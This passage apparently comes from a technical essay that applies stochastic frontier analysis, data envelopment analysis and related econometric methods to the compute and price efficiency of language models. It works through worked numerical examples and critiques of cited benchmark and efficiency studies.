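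| Noise in the score | σv | Estimated u | 95% interval for u | Interval as a compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.80 | 1.1 to 10 |
| Nine runs, half the noise variance removable | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.06 to 0.77 | 1.2 to 9 |
| Nine runs, all of it removable | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.28 to 0.66 | 2.3 to 7 |

The middle row is closer to what evaluators can expect, since reruns could remove only about half of the total variance on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging the nine runs does not remove luck in the draw of questions or in training, any error in the recorded compute, or faults that affect all nine runs, such as a tight memory limit.

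Reruns matter most on short tests. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview's run-to-run standard deviation was only about 0.07 log-odds. A test would have to be as short as about 30 questions for run-to-run variation alone to produce a σv of 0.3. On a long test, reruns are mainly useful for showing that most of the scatter must come from other sources.

An analyst who overlooks that other scatter will overestimate inefficiency. Suppose the true σv is 0.3, but the analyst fixes it at 0.1 because the averaged runs vary that little. The subtraction then leaves a variance of 0.138 for inefficiency instead of 0.058, and the estimate of average inefficiency rises from 0.32 to 0.49 log-odds. It is safer to set the noise variance to sᵢ²/Kᵢ + ω², where ω is the standard deviation of the noise that reruns don't capture. The variance measured from reruns is then only a lower bound on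 the noise variance. The formula for the draw of questions supplies one part of ω, and the analyst has to estimate the rest from the residuals.

Two independent measurements of each model can also replace the assumptions about the shapes of u and v. An evaluator could split a benchmark's questions into two halves and score every model on both. Luck with questions and answers differs between the halves, but the model's inefficiency is the same in both. Among models with similar compute, the covariance of the two scores therefore equals the variance of the component common to both. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2025), in *Assignment at the Frontier*, point to a 1967 result by Ignacy Kotlarski that extends this idea from the variance to the whole distribution. They treat the sales of several apartments in one building as repeated measurements of the location's value.

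Measuring each model twice doesn't require inefficiency to be skewed, so it can detect differences that a half-normal fit would miss. But it recovers only the distribution of f(x) − u. If every developer is at least one log-odds short of best practice, the two measurements will not reveal that shared shortfall.

### Panels of developers, models and runs

Economists have long used another kind of repetition, in which they observe the same farm or firm year after year. Such data are called a panel. The simplest panel method, by Schmidt and Sickles, gives each firm i its own constant cᵢ in the regression and then measures every firm against the best one:

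uᵢ = max(c) − cᵢ

It requires no assumption about the distribution of u, but it treats the best firm as fully efficient and assumes inefficiency never changes. Which firm looks best also depends partly on luck. If 20 equally efficient firms had constants with a noise of 0.1, the largest constant would be about 0.19 above the average, and the average firm would seem inefficient by that amount.

Later models relaxed the assumption that inefficiency is constant. Kumbhakar, Parmeter and Zelenyuk (2018), in *Stochastic Frontier Analysis*, review them and describe a 1992 model by George Battese and Tim Coelli as the most popular version:

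uᵢₜ = uᵢ × exp(γ(t − T))

Here t is the period, T is the last period, and uᵢ is the firm's inefficiency in that last period. With γ = −0.5, a developer with an inefficiency of 0.2 in its latest model generation had 0.33 one generation earlier and 0.54 two generations earlier. Every firm follows the same curve, so the ranking of firms never changes, and the model would not fit a developer that fell behind after losing its best researchers.

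William Greene objected to both approaches for a different reason. As Greene (2005), in *Fixed and Random Effects in Stochastic Frontier Models*, points out, they put every lasting difference between firms into the inefficiency term, including differences that have nothing to do with waste. A farm on poor soil would count as badly run. His "true" fixed-effects model gives each firm a constant αᵢ that doesn't count as inefficiency, and adds a separate inefficiency term that varies from year to year:

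yᵢₜ = αᵢ + f(xᵢₜ) + vᵢₜ − uᵢₜ

The number of constants grows with the number of firms, and each αᵢ is fitted to its own firm's few observations, so it absorbs some of their scatter. Greene found little bias with ten or more periods per firm, but the simulations in *Gaussian Process Stochastic Frontiers with Two-Way Fixed Effects* (Nie, Pan and Zhang, 2026) found much more. With a true σv of 0.1, Greene's estimator put the noise at practically zero with ten periods and at about 0.02 with 20. Its estimates of σu were less affected. The data of Mertens and colleagues include 122 models from ten major developers, or about 12 per developer, so a study of language models would be in the range where this matters. *Consistent Estimation of the Fixed Effects Stochastic Frontier Model* (Chen, Schmidt and Wang, 2011) and *Consistent Estimation of the "True" Fixed-effects Stochastic Frontier Model* (Belotti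 and Ilardi) both address the problem. Belotti and Ilardi subtract each firm's consecutive observations from one another, which cancels αᵢ before estimation.

The most general models have both kinds of lasting difference. Tsionas and Kumbhakar (2014), in *Firm-heterogeneity, persistent and transient technical inefficiency*, split the error into four parts: a firm effect, persistent inefficiency, transient inefficiency and noise. For language models, the data have two further dimensions, benchmarks and runs, and the equation could look like this:

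score = f(compute) + α − η − u + w + v

| Dimension | Counterpart in farm data | Term | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | farm | α − η | data and methods that a developer reuses in every model |
| Model | year | u | a training run that used its compute badly |
| Benchmark | crop | w | strengths that happen to match the questions |
| Run | none | v | variation between answers |

Several runs of each test separate v from w, several benchmarks separate w from u, and several models per developer separate u from the developer's lasting position. Luck in training remains part of u.

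### What a developer effect means

Panel data cannot separate α from η. Adding 0.5 to a developer's α and 0.5 to its η changes none of its predicted scores. *Estimation of firm-level productivity changes in the Indian power sector* (2013) calls this "a fundamental problem of identification" for any model in which both terms are constant over time.

Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft turned compute into performance about 26 times as efficiently as DeepSeek. If this gap is inefficiency (η), DeepSeek wasted most of its compute and could have caught up by using better practices. If it reflects a different frontier (α), the cause may be that Microsoft trained its small models on text written by larger ones.

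In *Technical efficiency in competing panel data models*, Kumbhakar, Lien and Hardaker (2011) applied several models to the same Norwegian grain farms and showed how much depends on the choice of model.

| Treatment of lasting differences between farms | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| None of them count as inefficiency | 0.91 |
| All of them count as inefficiency | 0.64 |
| The model splits them | 0.78 |

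The farms' ranking also changed. Kendall's tau between the first two treatments was 0.68, so about one pair of farms in six switched order. The economists suspect that the truth lies between the extremes and prefer the split. But the data contained only 687 observations on 533 farms, so most farms appeared only once and the split depends heavily on assumptions.

The main assumption is again about the shape of the distributions. The model treats α as normal and η as half-normal, so it separates them by the skewness of the developer effects. Even if every difference between developers were inefficiency, the skewness would be about 1.0, and any variation in α would reduce it. With ten major developers, the sampling error of the skewness is 0.6 or more. Badunenko and Kumbhakar's *When, Where and How to Estimate Persistent and Transient Efficiency* addresses the same difficulty of telling the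 two terms apart, which is more serious with ten developers than with hundreds of farms.

Outside evidence can help show whether a gap between developers reflects inefficiency or a different frontier. If a developer publishes its training method and others then match its results with the same compute, their earlier gap was due to inefficiency. If the advantage depends on a large teacher model or on data that others cannot get, a different frontier is the better description. The choice also depends on the question. Someone asking how much performance the world's compute could produce with the best methods should count the whole gap as inefficiency, but someone judging how well a developer uses the resources it has should not.

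### Models that never come out

All these methods use the scores of released models. Labs can withhold disappointing models, so the sample may lack the least efficient ones, which form the tail that the composed-error model relies on.

Even a small amount of selection does damage. Suppose inefficiency is half-normal with σu = 0.4 and labs withhold every model with u above 0.6, which means using about six times as much compute as necessary. This removes only 13% of models but cuts the third central moment of u by nearly nine-tenths.

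| Quantity | Average inefficiency (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 0.32 |
| Released models | 0.25 |
| Estimate from skewness, released models | 0.15 |
| Estimate from variance with measured noise, released models | 0.21 |

With 50 released models, the skewness would have the wrong sign almost half the time. Selection shrinks the variance of u less than its third moment, so measuring the noise also gives some protection against selection.

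The example is a favorable case because it assumes that labs observe u. But a lab sees only the score, so it also withholds unlucky models and releases lucky ones. The noise in the released scores then averages above zero, which pushes the fitted frontier up.

An analyst can build the cut-off into the distribution of u, but must then estimate one more parameter from the same residuals. Better data would help more. Researchers who train a series of small models can publish every result, including the failures, and a developer could do the same for its internal runs. Without such data, an estimate of average inefficiency applies only to released models, and it is probably too low for those.

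### Compute chosen with the methods in mind

The standard model also assumes that inefficiency is unrelated to compute, but labs have good reason to choose their compute based on how well their methods work. A lab that knows its methods work well may be willing to pay for a larger training run, while a lab with weak methods may stop early.

Suppose that models trained with 10²³ operations have an average inefficiency of 0.6 log-odds, and an equal number of models trained with 10²⁵ have an average of 0.2. The frontier rises by 0.79 for every tenfold increase in compute, or 1.58 between the two groups. The average score rises by 1.98, because inefficiency also falls by 0.4, so a regression gives a slope of 0.99. The standard model then raises this line by the overall average inefficiency of 0.4. The resulting frontier is 0.2 too low for the small models and 0.2 too high for the large ones,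 so both groups appear to have the same average inefficiency of 0.4.

The bias could also go the other way. A lab with efficient methods might train a smaller model because it can reach its target score more cheaply, and the estimated slope would then be too flat.

Developer constants such as Greene's remove the part of the bias that comes from lasting differences between labs, since they compare each model only with others from the same developer. Farsi, Filippini and Kuenzle caution that a fixed-effects model may overestimate inefficiency when lasting differences are correlated with the inputs, and they build the correlation into a random-effects model instead. Neither solution works if a lab decides how much compute to use model by model, for instance by testing several recipes in small runs and scaling up the best one. Economists would then usually look for an instrument, something that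 changes a lab's compute but is unrelated to the quality of its methods. A delayed delivery of chips might qualify, but such events are rare and labs seldom disclose them.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove propose a way to do without an instrument. They assume that at every level of input, some producers come arbitrarily close to full efficiency, a condition they call "assignment at the frontier". Leaving noise aside, the highest output at each input level is then the frontier, and the average shortfall follows:

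f(x) = sup(y | x)

E(u | x) = sup(y | x) − E(y | x)

"Sup" stands for the upper limit of the outputs seen at input x. In the example, if each group contains some models with almost no inefficiency, the best models at 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations differ by 1.58, which gives the correct slope of 0.79. This slope doesn't depend on how inefficient the other models are or why their labs chose that amount of compute. Missing failures don't affect the frontier either, because they come from the bottom of the distribution.

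The assumption fails if even the best producers fall short of the true frontier. If they fall short by the same amount at every input level, the estimated frontier has the right shape but is too low. If the shortfall varies with the input, the shape is wrong too. This is a risk for language models, because only a few labs can afford the largest training runs, and the labs with the best methods may have little interest in training small models from scratch. An estimated frontier that falls as compute rises would be a warning sign.

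### A lower bound on inefficiency

When few producers are close to the frontier, Ben-Moshe and Genesove recommend a lower bound on average inefficiency that doesn't require locating the frontier. It follows from an inequality that holds for any variable that cannot be negative:

E(u²)² ≤ E(u) × E(u³)

Let m be the mean of u, s its standard deviation and μ₃ its third central moment. Then E(u²) = m² + s² and E(u³) = m³ + 3ms² + μ₃. Substituting these and cancelling terms gives:

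s²m² + μ₃m − s⁴ ≥ 0

Solving for m gives the bound:

m ≥ (s/2) × (√(Skew² + 4) − Skew)

Skew is the skewness of u, or μ₃/s³. If u is symmetric, its skewness is zero and its mean is at least its standard deviation. The mean equals the bound when some producers are fully efficient and all the others have the same inefficiency.

For the half-normal example with σu = 0.4, the bound is 0.15, about half of the true mean of 0.32. In the previous section's case, where all developers lose about one log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is 0.2. That is far below the true mean, but it does establish that inefficiency exists, which a half-normal fit would miss. Repeated measurements let the analyst remove the noise from the variance and skewness, which is necessary to calculate the bound.

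Ben-Moshe and Genesove tested their methods on Chinese manufacturing firms in 28 industries between 2000 and 2006, with an average of about 32,000 observations per industry. Three of the industries show the range of results:

| Industry | Standard stochastic frontier | Inefficiency allowed to vary with inputs | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food processing | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Textiles | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
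| Apparel | 0.02 | 2.66 | 0.72 |

In apparel, the residuals have the wrong skewness, so the standard model estimates almost no inefficiency (0.02), which means a firm produces 98% of what best practice would allow. The flexible model estimates an inefficiency of 2.66, or 7% of best-practice output. Even with more than 46,000 observations, it is unclear which estimate is closer to the truth. The flexible model also estimates that more capital reduces apparel output, which suggests that the data contain few firms near the frontier.

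The standard estimate is below the bound in all 28 industries, which the economists take as evidence against the assumption that inefficiency is independent of inputs. But the bound may be too high, because it counts every lasting difference between firms as inefficiency, including those due to a better location or product. Developer effects for AI labs would raise the same problem. In textiles and four other industries, the bound is also higher than the flexible estimate, so at least one set of assumptions must be wrong there.

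We have far less data than this on language models. The flexible method estimates the variance, skewness and other features of the residuals separately at each input level, which is hardly feasible with a few hundred models. The bound needs only two numbers for the whole sample, so it is more practical.

### The shape of the frontier

So far the frontier has been a straight line in log-odds and log compute, and this choice also affects the split. Nie and colleagues instead use a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth curve without specifying its equation in advance. Their model also includes a constant for each firm and each year.

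A simulation study with a true noise level σv of 0.1 compared a flexible frontier curve with a translog frontier, which is quadratic in the logarithms of the inputs. When the true frontier had an S-shaped part that the quadratic could not follow, the translog models overestimated σv by 0.07 to 0.08 because their misfit went into the noise estimate. When the quadratic was correct, the flexible curve did only slightly worse than the translog. Leaving out year effects that were present in the data similarly raised the estimated noise to about twice its true value. For language models, the year effects correspond to the progress that all developers share.

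Nie and colleagues then applied three models to 90 Spanish dairy farms observed from 1999 to 2010. Average efficiency was 0.95 in all three models. Returns to scale were 0.90 with the flexible curve and 0.95 with the two quadratic ones, meaning that doubling every input would multiply milk output by 1.87 and 1.93 respectively. The 95% intervals overlap, so the difference is uncertain, but estimated returns to scale varied more with the choice of frontier than average efficiency did.

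For language models, the counterpart of returns to scale is the slope of the score against compute. Mertens and colleagues found that this slope was steeper among the major developers' smaller models (1.10) than among their larger ones (0.47). Suppose the frontier bends from the first slope to the second halfway through a range of four orders of magnitude of compute, with models spread evenly across the range. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0.79, and measured from it, the smallest and largest models look 0.32 log-odds worse than they are, while those in the middle look 0.32 better. The largest models would seem to waste about 60% of their compute only because the analyst fitted a straight line.

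The choice of inputs raises the same difficulty. Makieła addresses it by fitting a model for every combination of candidate variables and averaging the results, with each model weighted by how well the data support it. Ten candidates require 1,024 regressions, which a computer can fit quickly. The average doesn't depend on one analyst's choice among the ten, but it cannot account for an input that nobody recorded, such as the compute spent on a teacher model.

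## Envelopment analysis and its use on language models

Data envelopment analysis needs no equation for the frontier, but the analyst still has to decide which combinations of cost and score, besides the observed ones, count as attainable. This decision alone can change a model's efficiency from 1 to below 0.5.

### Three envelopes around five models

Suppose five models take the same test, and the analyst records what each run cost and what it scored.

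| Model | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 20% |
| B | $2 | 50% |
| C | $4 | 70% |
| D | $8 | 80% |
| E | $3 | 40% |

B costs less than E and scores higher, so E is inefficient under any method. The size of E's shortfall depends on what score the analyst thinks was achievable for $3.

The free disposal hull, which Deprins, Simar and Tulkens introduced in 1984 in a study of post offices, makes the weakest assumption, that waste is possible. If B reaches 50% for $2, then someone could also reach 50% for $3, or 40% for $2. The boundary is a staircase that rises to 50% at $2 and stays there until it rises to 70% at $4, where C sits. At $3 the best available score is B's 50%, so E's efficiency is 40/50, or 0.80.

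The envelope with variable returns to scale, by Banker, Charnes and Cooper (1984), adds convexity, the assumption that any weighted average of observed models is also attainable. Half of B and half of C would cost $3 and score 60%, so E's efficiency falls to 40/60, or 0.67. When the input is the cost of running the benchmark, a user could achieve this average by sending a random half of the questions to B and the rest to C, and would expect to pay $3 and get 60% right. When the input is training compute, nobody can combine half of one training run with half of another in this way.

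The original 1978 method also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that cost and score can grow or shrink by the same factor. B scores 25 points per dollar, more than any other model. Scaled up by half, B would cost $3 and score 75%. E scores 40% at that cost, so its efficiency is 40/75, or 0.53.

| Model | Free disposal hull | Variable returns | Constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
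| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Each assumption enlarges the set of attainable results, so the boundary can only move outwards and the efficiencies can only fall. D has the highest score on the test and the lowest efficiency under constant returns. Scaling B up four times, to $8, would give a score of 200%, and D's 80% is 0.40 of that. No percentage benchmark allows a score of 200%, so D's low efficiency comes from comparing it with an impossible result.

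Constant returns make sense when the output is the number of solved tasks. For $8, a user could run B on four different sets of 100 tasks and expect 200 solutions. A score on one fixed test cannot be scaled up this way, but it can be scaled down. Running B on half the questions and leaving the others blank would cost $1 and score 25%, which beats A. Economists use an envelope with non-increasing returns, which allows only downward scaling. It would give A an efficiency of 0.80 and leave the other four at their values under variable returns. This envelope suits a benchmark with running costs as the input better than the three in the table.

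Several benchmark papers draw a free disposal hull, which they call a "Pareto frontier", but do not calculate efficiencies. *DMind Benchmark* (2025), a test of knowledge about blockchain applications, calls a model "dominated" if it is more expensive and less accurate than a model on the frontier. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) applies the same rule to settings of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, with kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, as the score. The small Nano model without reasoning reached 0.750 at $0.27 per 1,000 calls, and the larger Mini reached 0.756 at $0.95. More reasoning effort pushed the larger models off the frontier because it raised their cost without a matching gain in accuracy. Nano and Mini would both have an efficiency of 1.00 on the free disposal hull, although Mini costs 3.5 times as much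 for a gain of 0.006. Such a frontier shows which options to rule out, but not whether a more expensive option on it is worth the extra money.

### The linear programs

One program with different conditions produces all three envelopes. To evaluate model o, the computer looks for the mixture of observed models that costs no more than o and scores as far above it as possible:

maximise φ

subject to Σ λⱼxⱼ ≤ xₒ

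Σ λⱼyⱼ ≥ φyₒ

λⱼ ≥ 0 for every model j

Here xⱼ and yⱼ are the cost and score of model j, and λⱼ is its weight in the mixture. φ is the ratio of the mixture's score to model o's score, and model o's efficiency is 1/φ. The analyst solves the program once for each model. Each additional input or output adds one constraint.

| Envelope | Condition on the weights | Solution for E | φ | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
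| Constant returns | none beyond λ ≥ 0 | 1.5 of B | 1.875 | 0.53 |
| Variable returns | weights sum to 1 | 0.5 of B, 0.5 of C | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Free disposal hull | one weight is 1, the rest are 0 | 1 of B | 1.25 | 0.80 |

For E, the weighted cost must be at most $3. Under constant returns, the whole $3 goes to B, which yields the most points per dollar. Under variable returns, the weights must sum to 1, and the best $3 mixture combines B and C and scores 60%, compared with 55% for B with D and 53% for A with C. The free disposal hull requires no linear programming, only a search through the models that cost $3 or less.

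This version of the program raises the score at a given cost. The input-oriented version, which Farrell used, lowers the cost at a given score. B reaches E's 40% for $2, which gives E an efficiency of 2/3 on the free disposal hull. Under variable returns, a mixture of one-third A and two-thirds B reaches 40% for $1.67, which gives E an efficiency of 0.56. Under constant returns, 0.8 of B reaches it for $1.60, which gives 0.53. The two orientations are guaranteed to agree only under constant returns, so an analyst who assumes variable returns should state the orientation along with the result.

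Scale efficiency is the constant-returns efficiency divided by the variable-returns efficiency, and is supposed to show how much a unit loses by being the wrong size. Ray (2014), in *Data Envelopment Analysis*, notes that economists now use the method extensively for this purpose. D's scale efficiency is 0.40/1.00 = 0.40. For a factory, this might mean that two smaller plants would produce more, but for a benchmark score it mostly reflects that the last points are the hardest to gain and that scores cannot exceed 100%.

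Charnes and colleagues introduced the method as a ratio, which gives the same results. They wanted to evaluate public programmes, whose inputs and outputs often have no market prices to use as weights. The method gives each unit the weights that maximise its ratio of weighted outputs to weighted inputs, provided that no unit's ratio exceeds 1 with the same weights. Nobody has to decide in advance how much accuracy is worth in seconds or dollars. But because each unit has its own weights, two units may both have an efficiency of 1.00 for entirely different reasons.

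### Efficient by default

Under variable returns, the highest-scoring model and the cheapest model are always rated efficient. No average of models can score higher than the best one, so D would keep its efficiency of 1.00 if it cost $800 instead of $8. No average can cost less than the cheapest model either, so A would keep its 1.00 with a score of 1%. The free disposal hull has the same property. In a textbook example from *Frontier and Efficiency Analysis*, one unit produces an output of 1 from 2 of capital and 2 of labour, while another produces 3 from 3 of capital and the same labour. The first has an efficiency of 1.00 under variable returns, because no other unit uses as little capital, and 0.43 under constant returns.

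Each added input or output creates another such place on the frontier. If the analyst adds speed as an output and E answers more questions per minute than the other four models, E is fully efficient under variable returns and on the free disposal hull, even though it still costs more than B and scores less.

This makes it easy to misread a claim that a system is on the frontier. *CP-Agent* reports that its programming-contest system is on the variable-returns frontier of cost and problems solved with each of three underlying models. The system raised the share of problems solved from 25.8% to 48.5% on one test. If it had the highest share in each comparison, as this rise suggests, it would be on the frontier regardless of its cost. Its place there would then show only that no other method solved more problems, which is already clear from the scores.

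### Word vectors against transformers, 2022

*Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* (2022) appears to be the first application of the method to language models. All the models in it predate ChatGPT. The output of most interest is the average score on GLUE, a set of nine English comprehension tasks, and the other is throughput, the number of examples a model processes per second. The inputs are training time and the logarithm of the number of trainable parameters. The researchers collected more than 100 measurements and kept four, following a rule of thumb that there should be at least twice as many units as inputs and outputs combined. With too many measurements, nearly every model comes out efficient for the reason described above.

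The study compared five transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, each trained at three learning rates (how much each training step adjusts the model). It also included nine simple baselines that classify text from word counts (TF-IDF) or from ready-made numerical representations of words (GloVe).

| Model | GLUE score | Constant returns | Variable returns |
|---|---|---|---|
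| GloVe, 50 numbers per word | 0.408 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TF-IDF, 1,000 words | 0.591 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| roberta-base, learning rate 10⁻⁴ | 0.830 | 0.501 | 1.000 |
| bert-large, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 0.800 | 0.385 | 0.835 |
| bert-large, learning rate 10⁻³ | 0.378 | 0.225 | 0.312 |

The GloVe baseline has the second-lowest GLUE score of all 24 entries and is fully efficient under both assumptions. Its classifier has the fewest parameters to train, which guarantees an efficiency of 1.000 under variable returns. Roberta-base has the highest GLUE score, so it is also guaranteed 1.000 under variable returns and would have scored the same if training had taken ten times as long. The study concludes that both models "perform well overall", but their variable-returns scores show only that one is the smallest and the other the most accurate.

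The constant-returns figure of 0.501 for roberta-base depends on taking the logarithm of the parameter count. The researchers did this because raw counts would only have separated transformers from everything else, and because they expected diminishing returns to size. But constant returns require an input with a true zero, which the logarithm of a count doesn't have, so the ratio between two models' inputs changes with the unit of counting. Roberta-base has about 125 million trainable parameters and the GloVe classifier about a hundred, so the logarithms are roughly 18.6 and 4.6, a ratio of four. If the researchers had counted parameters in tens, the logarithms would have been 16.3 and 2.3, a ratio of seven, and roberta-base's efficiency would probably have been lower.

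The transformers ran on machines with a graphics processor and the baselines on machines without one, so differences in training time and throughput partly reflect the hardware. Timing errors may also have affected the results. The TF-IDF baseline with 500 words has a higher GLUE score (0.610) and fewer parameters than the one with 1,000, yet the study classes only the larger one as efficient. The larger one must therefore have trained faster or processed more examples per second. A bigger vocabulary shouldn't make a classifier faster, so the difference was probably a timing error.

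The study's most convincing evidence of inefficiency comes from comparing learning rates. The variable-returns efficiency of bert-large is 0.312 at a learning rate of 10⁻³ and 0.835 at 10⁻⁵, and roberta-base ranges from 0.654 to 1.000. Each comparison uses the same architecture, data and type of machine, so most of the gap comes from a poor training setting. This is waste in Farrell's sense, but it can be seen in the GLUE scores of 0.378 and 0.800 without computing an envelope.

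### Price and quality in 2026

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) applied the constant-returns program to 318 models on OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many companies. The input was a blend of each model's prices for input and output tokens on 28 March 2026, and the output was a quality score between 0 and 100. Only two models were efficient, both from the company Liquid and priced at $0.01 per million tokens. The average efficiency was 0.087, and 88.7% of the models were below 0.2.

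With one input and one output, constant returns reduce the whole method to a division. The best mixture always consists of the model with the highest ratio of quality to price, scaled to the right size. Every other model's efficiency is its own ratio divided by that one:

efficiency = (quality/price) / (highest quality/price of any model)

For E in the five-model example, this is 13.3/25, or 0.53, which matches the linear program. Du's efficiencies are therefore quality-to-price ratios, scaled so that the best is 1. The two Liquid models alone set that scale. If Liquid had charged 2 cents instead of 1, its efficiencies would have halved to 0.5 on the old scale, and a Google model with 0.689 would have had the highest ratio among the vendors that Du lists. The efficiency of every model other than Liquid's would then have risen by 45%, with no change in its price or quality.

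Du takes the reciprocal of the average efficiency, 0.087, and infers that a typical model costs 11.5 times as much as its frontier equivalent. But this calculation doesn't give the average cost ratio. For example, two models with efficiencies of 0.16 and 0.014 also average 0.087, but they cost about 6 and 71 times as much as the frontier model for the same quality, an average of about 39 times.

Price influences these ratios far more than quality does. Input prices run from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, a 15,000-fold range, while the quality scores run from 35 to 95, less than a threefold range. The ranking by efficiency is therefore close to a ranking by price. In *GlobalDentBench* (2026), a dentistry test, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview scored 61.59% at $3.72 per 1,000 queries, and Grok-4 scored 57.77% at $38.14. Measured against Gemini alone, Grok-4 has an efficiency of 0.94 if the analyst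 compares only scores and 0.09 if they divide score by cost.

Du changed the quality scores by 20% and found that the ranking stayed the same, with a rank correlation of 1.000. The wide range of prices can explain most of this. Changing two models' quality by 20% in opposite directions shifts their relative scores by a factor of 1.5, which is small next to a 15,000-fold range of prices. Even so, separate random changes of that size would probably swap enough neighbouring models to lower the correlation to about 0.99. Raising or lowering all the scores by the same 20% would give a correlation of exactly 1.000, because the common factor cancels in the formula. If Du did this, the test could not have failed. Either way, the test provides little evidence about whether the quality scores are right.

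The origin of those scores is unclear. Du calls them "a heuristic composite" based on benchmark performance but does not give a formula or name the benchmarks. The OpenRouter data contain only names, vendors, prices and context windows (how much text a model can take in), so the quality scores must have come from somewhere else. Few public benchmarks cover all 318 models, many of which are small or obscure.

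Like the Epoch index, Du's quality scale may have an arbitrary zero, since nothing in its description indicates that a score of zero means no ability. Suppose one model has a quality of 40 and costs 1 cent, and another has a quality of 90 and costs 10 cents. They score 40 and 9 points per cent, so the better model has an efficiency of 0.23. If every score were 30 points lower, the models would have qualities of 10 and 60 and ratios of 10 and 6, and the better model's efficiency would be 0.60.

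Du also ran the program with variable returns to scale and found a rank correlation of 0.772 with the original ranking, which Du considers only partly robust. The returns-to-scale assumption therefore changes the order of the models far more than the 20% change in quality does.

Du's main evidence that open models outperform closed ones is the average efficiency by vendor, which is 0.778 for Liquid, 0.258 for Meta, 0.115 for OpenAI and 0.039 for Anthropic. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from a separate analysis of late 2025, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Du attributes the low values of closed vendors to premium pricing "rather than technological inferiority". This is right. The efficiencies measure what buyers pay per point of quality, and they count a point at the top of the scale the same as one at the bottom, even though a buyer who needs a quality of 90 has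 no use for a model that offers 40 at a hundredth of the price.

### Frontier shift and catch-up

Efficiency at one date doesn't show whether a model improved or its rivals fell behind. The Malmquist index, which Färe and colleagues brought into data envelopment analysis in 1994, measures a unit at two dates against the frontiers of both:

M = √[D₁(2)/D₁(1) × D₂(2)/D₂(1)]

The subscript gives the frontier and the number in brackets gives the data, so D₁(2) is the efficiency of the unit's results at the second date, measured against the frontier of the first. A value of M above 1 means that productivity has grown. The index splits exactly into two factors:

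catch-up = D₂(2)/D₁(1)

frontier shift = √[D₁(2)/D₂(2) × D₁(1)/D₂(1)]

Suppose that a year after the five-model test, B's price has halved, so it scores 50% for $1, and E's developer has replaced E with a model that scores 60% for $2. Under constant returns, the frontier has risen from 25 to 50 points per dollar, and the developer's model has gone from 13.3 to 30.

| Measured data | Against the old frontier | Against the new frontier |
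|---|---|---|
| Old model E: 13.3 points per dollar | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| New model: 30 points per dollar | 1.20 | 0.60 |

Catch-up is 0.60/0.53, or 1.125, and the frontier shift is √(2 × 2), or 2, so the developer's productivity has grown by a factor of 2.25. It has moved only slightly closer to best practice, because best practice doubled in the meantime. As the table suggests, the square root is unnecessary here, because with one input and one output under constant returns, M is the growth of the unit's own output-to-input ratio and the frontier shift is the growth of the best ratio.

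Du calculated the index for three periods.

| Period | Catch-up | Frontier shift | Malmquist index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to early 2024 | 0.733 | 2.909 | 2.132 |
| Early 2024 to late 2024 | 0.994 | 4.133 | 4.107 |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | 1.035 | 1.000 | 1.035 |

Du concludes that the frontier shift was the main driver in all periods. The table supports this for the first two periods, but in the last the frontier did not move, and the whole 3.5% gain is catch-up. The three index values multiply to about 9, which means quality per dollar grew ninefold. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.3% cost reduction at equal quality that Du reports for the same years, a factor of about 143, though the two figures may describe different sets of models.

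The index needs a unit that exists at both dates, and Du does not say which units the calculation follows. If the unit is a particular model, M usually reflects only price cuts, because a released model usually keeps the same quality. If the unit is a vendor, M also reflects the arrival of new models.

Economists call the frontier shift "technical change", and Du attributes the 2024 value of 4.133 to better architectures and faster software. But a price cut has the same effect on the index as a better model. Du also dates a break in the price trend to May 2024 and says that competition then replaced technology as the main force behind falling prices, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek started a price war. The fourfold frontier shift covers the same months, and prices and a quality score cannot show how much of it came from cheaper computation and how much from lower profit margins.

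### A cost frontier for random producers

*Cost-of-Pass* avoids some of these problems by working with one question at a time. For each question, Erol and colleagues divide a model's average cost per attempt, C, by its probability of success, R:

cost of pass = C/R

The frontier for that question is the lowest such cost among all models. This amounts to an envelope with constant returns, with money as the input and correct answers as the output. The assumption of constant returns holds almost exactly here, because twice as many attempts cost twice as much and yield twice as many correct answers on average. Random failures are treated as part of production rather than as bad luck, so a model that fails often has a higher cost per correct answer.

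The frontier for a whole benchmark is the average of these minimum costs, and the cheapest model can differ from question to question. Suppose model X needs 2 cents for a correct answer to one question and $1 for another, and model Y needs 50 cents for each. X averages 51 cents and Y averages 50, but the frontier averages 26 cents. A user could reach the frontier only by knowing in advance which model to send each question to.

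Erol and colleagues assume that the human expert always succeeds. Without the expert, a single question that no model can solve would make the average cost infinite. They estimate the expert's fee at $20 for an AIME problem, $58 for a graduate-level science question from GPQA-Diamond, and 2 cents for a two-digit addition. They found that the models could do without the expert only on addition and on BBQ, a test of social bias.

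On hard tests, the expert's fee largely determines the results. Each model attempted every question eight times and was charged the fee if all eight attempts failed. Llama-3.1-8B's cost of $15.33 on AIME 2024 is the $20 fee for the 23 problems it never solved, averaged over all 30. Its own attempts add almost nothing, at about a fiftieth of a cent each. With Indian instead of American wages, the fee falls to $4.55 and Llama's cost to $3.49. The order of some models also changes. OpenAI's o1 is cheaper than DeepSeek-R1 at American wages ($2.85 against $3.41) but more expensive at Indian ones ($1.29 against $0.84), because a lower fee makes failures less costly and o1's own high price matter more.

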